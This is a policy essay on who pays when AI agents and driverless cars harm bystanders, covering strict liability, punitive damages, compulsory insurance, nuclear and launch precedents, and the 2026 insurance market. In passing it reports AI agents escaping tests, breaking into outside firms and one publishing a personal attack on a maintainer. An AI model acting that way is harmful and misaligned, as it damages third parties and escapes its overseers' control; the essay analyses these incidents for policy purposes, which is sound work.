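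That reply covers only the benefits that somebody pays the developer for. If rival companies learn from a robotaxi's mistakes, the tester pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it will test too little. Weil accepts a version of this point, since he expects developers to underfund safety research even when they are liable, and he suggests prizes and subsidies. These are better than weaker liability because a government can direct a subsidy to tests whose results everyone will share, whereas weaker liability is worth most to the companies that do the most harm.

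The strongest objection to strict liability is that courts may set damages too low. The robotaxi company discussed earlier can spend $50,000 on sensors that would halve its 2 in 100 chance of hitting a pedestrian. The injury would cost $10 million, but suppose a court would award only $3 million. Under strict liability, the sensors save the company $30,000 in expected damages and $10,000 of its own losses, so it doesn't buy them. Under negligence, it expects to pay $60,000 in damages without the sensors and nothing with them. Including its own losses, the sensors now save it $70,000, so it buys them.

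Awards for death are probably too low. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that American courts value a death at somewhat less than regulators do, largely because they leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. But negligence works in the example only because the court knows that the company should have fitted the sensors. With a new technology, the evidence of which precautions the developer should have taken is in its own files. A scheme can get most of the advantage of both rules by making the developer strictly liable to bystanders and requiring, as a condition of the permit, the precautions that regulators already know are worthwhile.

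### Who pays the bystander

During a test the developer usually runs the system itself, so an injured bystander has one company to sue. After release, the harm might come from the developer's training, another firm's changes to the model or the deployer's instructions. Some American states apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole judgment from any one of the responsible companies. That company can then seek the others' shares from them. In other states the victim can collect only each company's own share, so they lose the share of any company that has gone bankrupt.

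Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would divide liability using the log of what the agent did. One of the cases is a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to write code and blog, and had not read the post. Yao separates harm that follows from a plan the user authorised from harm that happens after an agent has drifted away from one. For drift, Yao borrows the rule that employers are not normally liable for employees who go off on business of their own, and looks to the developer instead. This is a sensible way to split liability between two companies but a poor way to decide whether the maintainer is compensated, because the companies hold the log.

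Britain separates those two matters for self-driving cars by making the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money afterwards. The victim has to prove that the car at least partly caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can pay less if the victim was partly to blame. It can start recovering the money once it and the victim have settled the amount.

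The manufacturer pays only if the insurer pursues it and wins under ordinary law, which may mean proving negligence or a defect. If that proof costs more than the claim is worth, the insurer spreads the loss across everyone's premiums. The rule also doesn't help someone hit by a prototype that the government hasn't approved.

Applying the same rule to AI agents would require something like a number plate, since a firm can't claim from an insurer it can't identify. A compensation fund avoids this problem. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* describes a fund that manufacturers of highly automated cars would pay into, and which would compensate injured people whether or not anyone was at fault. A similar fund could pay a firm that knows an AI agent damaged its systems but doesn't know whose agent it was. However, careful developers would pay for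 careless ones unless contributions depended on each company's record.

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2020) proposes that damages for an accident go to the state rather than to the victims. The 2019 working paper starts with a collision between two driverless cars in which each owner loses $25,000.

| Rule | Each owner's own loss | Paid to the other owner | Received from the other owner | Paid to the state | Each owner bears |
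|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Ordinary strict liability | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The accident cost $50,000, and the last row is the only one that gives each owner a $50,000 incentive to avoid it by buying a safer car or travelling less. Ordinary strict liability gives owners no more incentive than no liability, because the two payments cancel. The result is the same if manufacturers pay the state, as long as they pass the cost on to owners as a per-mile charge.

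Injured people would rely on their own insurance. They and the injurer would also have a shared reason to hide the accident, since reporting it would cost them a combined $50,000. Shavell thinks the state can prevent this for driverless cars by requiring reports from the systems that record their movements. He is less sure about recommending the rule for other activities, where accidents are easier to hide.

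He also accepts that ordinary strict liability gives fairly good incentives when injurers and victims are separate groups, as when a robotaxi hits a pedestrian or an agent breaks into a clinic's server. The company then bears the whole loss by paying the victim, so there is no reason to make it pay the state instead. Liability to the state is more useful when two companies' robotaxis collide, or when a court orders a developer to pay more than the victim lost.

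For tests, the simplest rule is that the bystander claims from whoever holds the permit. For released agents, the bystander should be able to claim the full amount from the deployer or its insurer, and whichever of them pays should be able to recover from the developer without proving carelessness. Otherwise strict liability would stop at the deployer, which often has the least control over how the model behaves.

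### Harm too large to compensate

A disaster could cost more than a developer's assets and insurance combined. The developer would then be judgment-proof, so ordinary damages do little to make it prevent the worst cases. Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for both the harm and the disaster it risked.

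Suppose a test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar loss. The expected harm is $10 million, but no court could collect a trillion dollars afterwards. The same test also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller mishap that reveals the danger. If the developer must pay $1 billion when the mishap happens, its expected payment is $10 million, equal to the expected harm. The payment is proportional to the risk of disaster, so a developer that halves that risk halves the payment.

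Near misses differ in how much they reveal, and Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that takes account of this. The punitive damages owed to one victim are:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is this victim's loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should expect to cause. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against this victim's injury also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they reduce the risk of disaster by 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

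Suppose the 1 in 100 chance of a mishap is split equally between two kinds, either of which would cost a bystander $2 million. The total expected compensable harm is then $20,000, and one victim's loss is 100 times that.

| Mishap | Chance | Elasticity | Punitive damages | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escapes its test environment and takes over a server | 1 in 200 | 0.9 | $1.8 billion | $9 million |
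| Agent overwrites a stranger's files because of an ordinary bug | 1 in 200 | 0.1 | $200 million | $1 million |

The expected payments still add up to $10 million, but the developer has nine times as much reason to prevent the escape as to prevent the bug. Weil needs this weighting because, as he concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a developer might otherwise get rid of the warning signs without doing much to prevent the disaster.

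The method fails if there are too few mishaps for every disaster. In the first example there are 1,000. If the chance of a mishap were 1 in 10,000, there would be only ten, and each would have to cost the developer $100 billion. Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that mishaps closely connected to the disaster may be hard to find, and proposes making the government the insurer of last resort.

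Someone also has to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the payment should have been $100 million, and if it is 1 in 10,000, it should have been $10 billion. Weil proposes that experts testify about the developer's model, using evaluations of whether it can cause a particular disaster and whether it would. The jury would consider only what the developer knew or should have known when it decided to run the test. He argues that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the payment they expect on average. That is right for small errors, but when experts disagree by a factor of 100, the average depends mostly on the few highest estimates, and a developer could reasonably see the payment as a matter of luck.

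American law is a more immediate obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which a careful developer has not shown. Due process also limits how far they can exceed compensation. In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award against BMW that was 500 times the buyer's loss, and $1 billion in punitive damages for a $2 million mishap would be the same ratio. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, who would be most of a disaster's victims. A law that set out the formula in advance would help with the Court's concern about fair notice, but the ratio would still be hard to defend.

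Which developer pays also depends on chance. If 100 companies run identical tests, on average one pays $1 billion and 99 pay nothing. This is fair beforehand because every company faces the same risk, but it looks arbitrary afterwards. If the unlucky company has only $300 million, its expected payment was at most $3 million, less than a third of the expected harm. A victim who receives the full $1 billion collects 500 times what it lost. Sending everything above the victim's loss to the state would remove that windfall without changing the developer's incentive.

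A billion-dollar payment would also give developers a strong reason to hide mishaps. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own logs. Under Weil's rule, a search like that could bankrupt the company that ran it. Any version of the rule should therefore charge much less for a mishap that the developer reports promptly, and the permit should set the amounts before the test, when nobody knows which developer will be unlucky.

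### The law in December 2026

In the United States, a bystander hurt by an AI system usually has to prove negligence. According to Weil, a developer that does the standard safety training and testing is unlikely to be liable if someone bypasses its safeguards to run a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. The victim must identify a well-established precaution that the developer skipped and show that it would have prevented the injury.

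American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting and keeping tigers, and Weil wants them to add the development of frontier AI. Courts generally require that the activity be highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and that it be uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) rejects the second requirement. Under the rarity requirement, tests of AI agents by a handful of companies might qualify for strict liability today, but if thousands of firms ran similar tests, the claim would weaken even though the danger to bystanders had grown.

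Under product liability, a manufacturer is strictly liable if a particular item leaves the factory with a fault. But since an influential restatement of the law in 1998, most courts have decided whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which is close to negligence. Hyperdimensional explains that software makers have been hard to sue because most of this law grew up around physical things and physical harm, and because it is hard to say what care a programmer owes. After car crashes, Snap nevertheless faced liability over a filter that showed users their speed. A model that a developer tests but never sells may not count as a product.

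Since January, California's AB 316 has stopped defendants from blaming the AI system alone, but it does not make liability strict. A developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. Yao notes that the law also leaves open how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. Another California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which could give victims some of the evidence they need.

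The European Union has moved closer to strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or its link to the harm if the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. The manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

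The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A developer could also argue that it never put an internal prototype on the market. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, partly by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats both directives as evidence that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for victims to prove their case, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

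The Trump administration has presented liability as the alternative to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better. Bessent has also said that the government will not shield AI companies from liability, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

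Eastland reports that lawyers think cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against harm by AI agents. There are few precedents on who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be, and the deployer's instructions also affect what the agent does. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but objects to using this as an argument against regulation. He has the better case, because victims can't sue over break-ins they never hear about, and a rule that requires incidents to be reported is a form of regulation.

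Several members of Congress want to change the liability rules themselves.

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, in both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
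- Senate negotiators discussed a federal duty of care in September. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. The override could matter more to bystanders than the duty of care. Victims get no money from a duty that only the commerce secretary enforces, and a broad override might remove state rules such as AB 316 that help them sue. Weil wants any federal safety law to include a savings clause stating that it does not displace ordinary liability.

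By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They are preparing bills on company liability, independent testing and consumer protection for when they take control in January (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*). President Trump could veto them.

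### Losses that nobody pays for

Even a strict rule leaves gaps. The largest for AI agents is pure economic loss, which means lost money without injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In most American states and in England, people who suffer only this kind of loss through someone's negligence usually can't recover it. After a gas well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents temporarily moved out and local businesses lost customers. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not claim their lost income from the gas company.

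Suppose an agent knocks out a hosting company for a day, and 1,000 online shops that depend on it each lose $2,000 in profit. The hosting company may have a claim against the developer for its own damage, although courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The shops probably have no claim against the developer, because courts fear that if people could sue for lost profits alone, there would be no natural limit on the number of claims.

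There is an economic argument for part of this rule. If three-quarters of the shops' customers bought the same goods elsewhere that day, rival shops gained most of what these shops lost, and the net loss to society was closer to $500,000 than $2 million. Charging the developer $2 million would then be too much, but it should still pay something. A statute on AI agents could let any firm whose own systems an agent entered or disabled recover its investigation costs, repairs and lost profit. The regulator could account for losses further down the chain when it sets the fee, without deciding 1,000 separate claims.

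Even a strictly liable developer doesn't pay for harm that victims can't trace. If only one in four firms that an agent damages learns whose agent it was, the developer pays for only a quarter of the harm. Courts could multiply the damages by four, which would correct the developer's incentive on average, but the other three firms would still get nothing, and the developer would gain four times as much by hiding each incident. A duty to notify every affected firm does more good, because it lets those firms bring ordinary claims. Weil also warns that liability works badly for long chains of causation. If a company publishes information that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading developers respond by rushing out unsafe models, nobody harmed by those models could realistically sue the company that started the race.

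Claims are also harder to pursue across borders. Tran points out that a victim in one country and a developer in another may dispute which court has jurisdiction, which country's law applies and how much compensation is normal. A hospital that wins in its own courts may still be unable to collect if the developer has no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Until those exist, a developer's home country could let foreign bystanders claim under the same rule, and from the same funds, as its own residents.

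## Requiring insurance and setting the amount

Even under strict liability, a developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful. Governments often respond by requiring insurance, which compensates victims but makes the insured company more careful only under certain conditions.

### Why a firm declines a worthwhile precaution

In a hypothetical example, a firm with $10 million in assets wants to test an AI agent. The test has a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 million of damage to outside companies, and a better barrier around the test would remove that risk for $300,000. The barrier is worth its cost to society as a whole, because it prevents $1 million of expected harm. But the firm can lose only what it owns. If the damage happens, it loses its $10 million and closes, so the barrier saves it an average of 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000.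 That is less than the barrier costs, so the firm runs the test without it.

The firm is unlikely to solve this by buying insurance voluntarily. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If they buy full cover, 70% of the premium pays for liability they could not have paid themselves. For the firm with the agent, a fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $1 million, and $900,000 of it would pay for harm to others that the firm could not otherwise compensate.

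If the law requires the $100 million of cover anyway, the result depends on whether the insurer can tell if the firm has built the barrier. The table leaves out the insurer's overheads and profit.

| Situation | Firm's expected cost without the barrier | Firm's expected cost with it | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $300,000 | No barrier |
| Full cover, insurer can check | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | Barrier |
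| Full cover, insurer can't check | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 | No barrier |

An insurer that can check whether a firm has built the barrier charges $1 million without it and next to nothing with it, so a firm saves nearly $1 million by spending $300,000. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same either way, so no firm gains by building the barrier, and the insurer charges for the full risk.

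In the last row, the firm has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Uninsured, it would pay up to $100,000 for a barrier to protect its own $10 million, but once insured it would pay nothing, because an accident no longer costs it anything. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell (2005) proved more generally, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe care and link the premium to it, and weakens care if they can't.

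Requiring insurance improves a firm's decision about whether to test, even if the insurer can't observe how much care the firm takes. If the test would earn the firm $400,000, an uninsured firm will run it without the barrier, even though the expected harm is $1 million. A firm that must first pay a $1 million premium won't run the test.

Requiring less than $100 million of cover would also have led the firm to buy the barrier in this example. Most of the American statutes Shavell examined let a firm count its own assets towards the required amount. The firm then bears 1 per cent of that amount, partly as a premium and partly as a risk to its own money, so any requirement above $30 million makes the barrier worth buying for the firm. If the barrier cost $800,000, it would still be worth buying for society as a whole, but the firm would buy it only if the requirement were above $80 million.

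Requiring insurance, so that developers can pay, matters more when they are strictly liable to bystanders than when they are liable only for negligence. Low court awards also weaken strict liability more, for the same reason. A precaution that halves the risk saves an uninsured firm only half of what it expects to pay under strict liability, but all of it under negligence, because a firm that has taken due care owes nothing.

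As with strict liability, Shavell finds the case for compulsory insurance strong only for harm to outsiders. Requiring a firm to insure against harm to its own customers tends to do more harm than good. He also considers the complaint that premiums keep poor people out of worthwhile activities. Someone with little money may be unable to pay for motor insurance, even if they would gain a lot from driving. A company can usually borrow against its future profits, so a start-up with a promising test should be able to raise the premium from investors.

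Shavell finds that if insurers can't observe how much care a firm takes, it may be better to require the firm to hold assets than to buy insurance. Only firms with, say, $50 million of their own could run the test, and they would have all of it at stake. That would leave the testing of AI agents to large companies. Owners can also keep their assets out of reach of a judgment, for example by running the test through a subsidiary that owns little.

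### Fuel tanks and car drivers

The best evidence that insurance priced by risk reduces accidents comes from American petrol stations. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to have $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to pay for the clean-up. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's condition, and a fuel tax supplied the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

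*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years, using records of about 236,000 tanks. After Michigan's switch, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the neighbouring states. That is more than 3,000 leaks avoided in eight years, which saved about $400 million at the average clean-up cost of $125,000.

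The private premiums gave owners a financial reason to install safer tanks. Zurich, a large insurer, charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years. A previous leak added 10 to 20 per cent to the premium. Michigan's owners therefore replaced or closed old tanks before they leaked.

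Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance hid more leaks to avoid higher premiums, because an owner who failed to report a leak faced a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers test the soil before they take over a station. Riskier owners also couldn't have favored one kind of insurance, because the state fund was so cheap that everyone used it where it existed. A more serious limit is that every owner in the study was insured, so Yin and colleagues could only compare insurance that charged for risk with insurance that didn't. Their result therefore supports accurate premiums more than it supports compulsory insurance itself.

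Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain why fines and safety mandates do less than insurance to prevent tank leaks. Small firms escape fines by going bankrupt, and they ignore mandates. An owner can't ignore an insurer in the same way, because the station can't legally operate without a policy.

The evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states were making insurance compulsory. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. Cohen and Dehejia used the laws to isolate drivers who bought insurance only because they had to. Traffic deaths rose by about 2 per cent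 for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, which is consistent with moral hazard.

The 2 per cent figure rests on the assumption that the laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured. Cohen and Dehejia admit that this isn't quite true, because people who stayed uninsured were now breaking the law and may have driven more carefully to avoid notice. Their direct estimates of the laws' effect on deaths were sometimes negative and sometimes positive, depending on the years and controls they used. So the study gives good reason to believe that insured drivers take less care, but it doesn't show that compulsory insurance made the roads more dangerous overall.

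Together, the two studies fit Shavell's condition. A tank insurer can check a tank's age and material from a form, while a car insurer in the 1980s couldn't see whether a driver was tired or speeding. A robotaxi company is more like the tank owner, because its cars record what they do and an insurer can require access to the records as a condition of cover. But an insured driver still doesn't want to be in a crash, whereas nobody from the company is in an empty car. If the premium doesn't reflect how safely its cars drive, the company's only reasons to prevent crashes are to protect its reputation and keep its permit.

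### California's fixed $5 million

The simplest way to set the minimum is to write a sum into the law. California chose $5 million for driverless car tests in 2012, when the official value of a statistical life was $9.1 million. The minimum has not changed, but the official value is now $14.2 million, so the required insurance covers about a third of the value of one statistical life.

American courts usually award less for a death than the official value, so $5 million may cover what a company legally owes for a single fatality. Judging by the reported Cruise settlement, it probably won't cover someone who survives with severe injuries. It is far too little for a crash with many victims. If a robotaxi ran into a queue at a bus stop, killing three people and disabling six, the harm would be about $50 million, ten times the required cover, using the official value for the deaths and the National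 Safety Council's $1,167,000 for each disabling injury.

This matters little for Waymo, whose parent could pay for the bus stop crash many times over, but it matters for a start-up. A start-up with $2 million in assets and a $5 million policy bears more of the risk than it would uninsured, but it still has no financial reason to prefer a crash that injures one person to a crash that kills several, because either would exhaust its money.

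Higher cover doesn't have to be expensive if severe crashes are rare. If the test fleet has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the bus stop crash, raising its cover from $5 million to $50 million adds $9,000 to the expected claims. An insurer would charge more than that because it has to hold capital against the loss, but the premium would still be small compared with the cost of running a fleet.

There is some evidence against raising insurance minimums. According to *On the Road Again*, American states that raised their minimum motor cover between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher traffic death rates afterwards, other things being equal. The paper's explanation is that the higher minimums left some drivers with more insurance than they needed, so they took less care. States raise their minimums for many reasons, so the link may not be causal. Still, it suggests that a large increase in cover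 should come with a deductible, a part of each loss that the developer pays itself. The insurer can pay the bystander in full and then collect the deductible from the developer.

### Rocket launches and the maximum probable loss

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American rocket launches, calculates a separate insurance amount for each launch. It estimates the maximum probable loss, meaning the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The company must insure for that amount or show that it can pay it. The law caps the requirement at $500 million, or at the most insurance available on the world market at reasonable cost if that is less. Congress has repeatedly renewed a promise to consider paying claims above the insured amount, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today.

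This method can give different results for tests with the same expected harm. Tests A and B, from the section on estimating harm, are an example. The maximum probable loss is $1 million for Test A and $10 billion for Test B, which had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing that loss.

The amount of cover required depends heavily on the threshold. If the regulator ignored any loss with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, Test B would need no cover. Even with the FAA's threshold, the $500 million cap would leave 95 per cent of Test B's loss uninsured. The regulator also has to be able to estimate chances that small. The FAA can work out where debris would fall if a rocket broke up and how many people live there. A transport regulator could do something similar for driverless cars, using decades of crash records to find the worst crash that a car of a given size and speed could plausibly cause. It would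 also have to allow for a software fault that caused several crashes on the same day.

Nobody has a comparable model for AI agents, which may reach computers the developer has never heard of. The launch rule's clause about reasonable cost may be its most useful part for agents, because it lets a regulator set a high coverage target without forbidding every test that today's insurers can't cover.

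### Nuclear plants and a shared second layer

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with losses too large for any one operator's insurance. Each American nuclear power site now carries $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors contributing, the two layers total about $16.3 billion. The owners pay nothing into the second layer in advance, and it has never paid out because the private layer covered the claims after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

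The arrangement gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. It is also a partial subsidy, because it caps what the industry owes at $16.3 billion. Congress decides what happens beyond that. Compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed 10 trillion yen, or more than $60 billion, so a similar accident in the United States could leave most of the loss with victims or taxpayers. Each reactor also has the same maximum contribution, so a well-run plant owes as much for an accident at another plant as a badly run one does.

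*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a second layer for AI in which firms wouldn't pay equal shares. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from factors such as a firm's computing power, model size and AI revenue. Suppose a disaster cost $30 billion and the firm responsible could pay $12 billion. Four rivals with risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would then divide the remaining $18 billion, with the riskiest paying $7.2 billion and the least risky $1.8 billion.

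Friedman expects the firms to respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety tools and perhaps insuring each other. Moral hazard is a concern here too, since a firm might take more risks if its rivals will help pay. He would therefore make the responsible firm exhaust its own money first, but he worries that bankrupting it might interrupt important safety work or hand its staff and technology to a less careful company. One of his alternatives is to have rivals start paying at a fixed trigger and treat their payments as a loan that the responsible firm must repay.

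The proposal's first weakness is that computing power and revenue measure a firm's activity but reveal little about its care, so a developer couldn't lower its share by building better barriers. Rivals also keep their methods secret, which makes it hard for them to monitor each other, and an insurer that can't observe care has the same problem. The second weakness is that the pool would be small. Price-Anderson draws on dozens of owners whose reactors would mostly keep selling electricity after an accident elsewhere. Only a handful of firms build the most capable AI models, and a catastrophe serious enough to need the second layer could destroy investors' confidence in all of them at once.

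CSIS objects to copying Price-Anderson for AI on other grounds. The act covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under a single federal regulator, whereas firms of every kind have built the same few AI models into their business. This objection is strong for released models but much weaker for a developer's own tests, because few developers run them, each knows when it is running one, and the permit could say which tests count.

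| Scheme | What the operator must arrange | Who pays above that |
|---|---|---|
| California driverless car tests | $5 million | Nobody but the company itself |
| US rocket launches | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million | The federal government, up to roughly $4 billion, if Congress agrees |
| US nuclear plants | $500 million per site | All reactor owners, up to about $15.8 billion, and then whatever Congress decides |
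| Friedman's proposal for AI | No set amount | The other frontier developers, in proportion to risk |

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that would start once the industry had borne a set amount. Terrorism insurance in the United States has worked this way since 2002. But if the government charges developers little or nothing for the backstop, it will repeat the mistake of the state tank funds, which covered good and bad tanks for the same nominal fee.

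### What insurers will cover in late 2026

A legal requirement to buy insurance is useful only if somebody sells the policy. Insurers do cover driverless cars, and they have claims data from many millions of miles. For AI agents, much of the market is moving toward excluding the risk. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions this year. A standard form that took effect in January lets insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant who merely mentioned AI could lose cover. Some insurers may never use the exclusions.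 AIG, for instance, obtained the right to add one but says it has no current plans to.

Many older policies still cover AI by default because they don't mention it. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is of this "silent" kind. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and so gains if companies think their old policies are unreliable. Even if the estimate is right, silent cover does little for a permit scheme, because a regulator can't accept a policy as proof of ability to pay when the insurer may dispute whether it covers agents.

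Specialist policies explicitly cover the risk, but their limits are low. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Many of these policies also weren't designed to compensate bystanders. Munich Re's policy, for example, pays the company using an AI system if the system performs worse than an agreed target. Insurance would compensate a bystander whose server the system damaged only if it covered liability to third parties.

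The largest developers have more cover, though not nearly enough for a disaster. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that AI companies are considering setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies have also looked into captives, insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive without outside reinsurance adds no money to what the developer already has, and it probably can't pay if the developer fails. A permit that accepted one would therefore protect bystanders little better than the developer's promise to pay.

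If an AI agent breaks into a firm, the firm's own cyber insurance is currently the policy most likely to pay. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording after the test incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One question is whether an AI agent fits the usual definition of an attacker. If it doesn't, a victim could have to pay for its own investigation and repairs. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

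Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that these worries will prove exaggerated. They expect insurers to add explicit AI cover as losses accumulate, as happened with cyber insurance. That may be right in the long run, but cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and agents under test are already breaking into outside firms.

### Would insurers make AI developers safer?

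In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would get AI developers to take more care. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that cyber insurers would find out which precautions worked and reward customers who took them. Instead, insurers sent out long questionnaires, which might cover whether a company encrypted its data but couldn't show whether it did so properly. Most then set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improved its security paid about the same as before, so insurance gave it little reason to improve.

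Part of the trouble was that insurers lacked good data. Most victims of cyberattacks didn't have to report them, and attackers kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 caught insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some lawyers whom insurers supplied after a breach also discouraged written findings, because a plaintiff could use them in court. That reduced what the customer had to pay without making anyone safer, and it kept insurers from learning which precautions had failed.

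Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, because AI systems are even harder to assess than computer networks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) makes an exception for driverless cars, whose crashes are visible and common enough to model. The disagreement is therefore mostly about agents and other general-purpose systems.

Cristian Trout is more hopeful in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He argues that insurance reduces harm when companies were already taking too little care and the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. He finds the first condition easily met in frontier AI, because developers are racing for market share, could go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, and lose much of the benefit of their safety research to competitors. An insurer that covers several developers would gain from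 research that made all of them safer. Trout now works for AIUC, so he has an interest in the answer, but he did the research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it.

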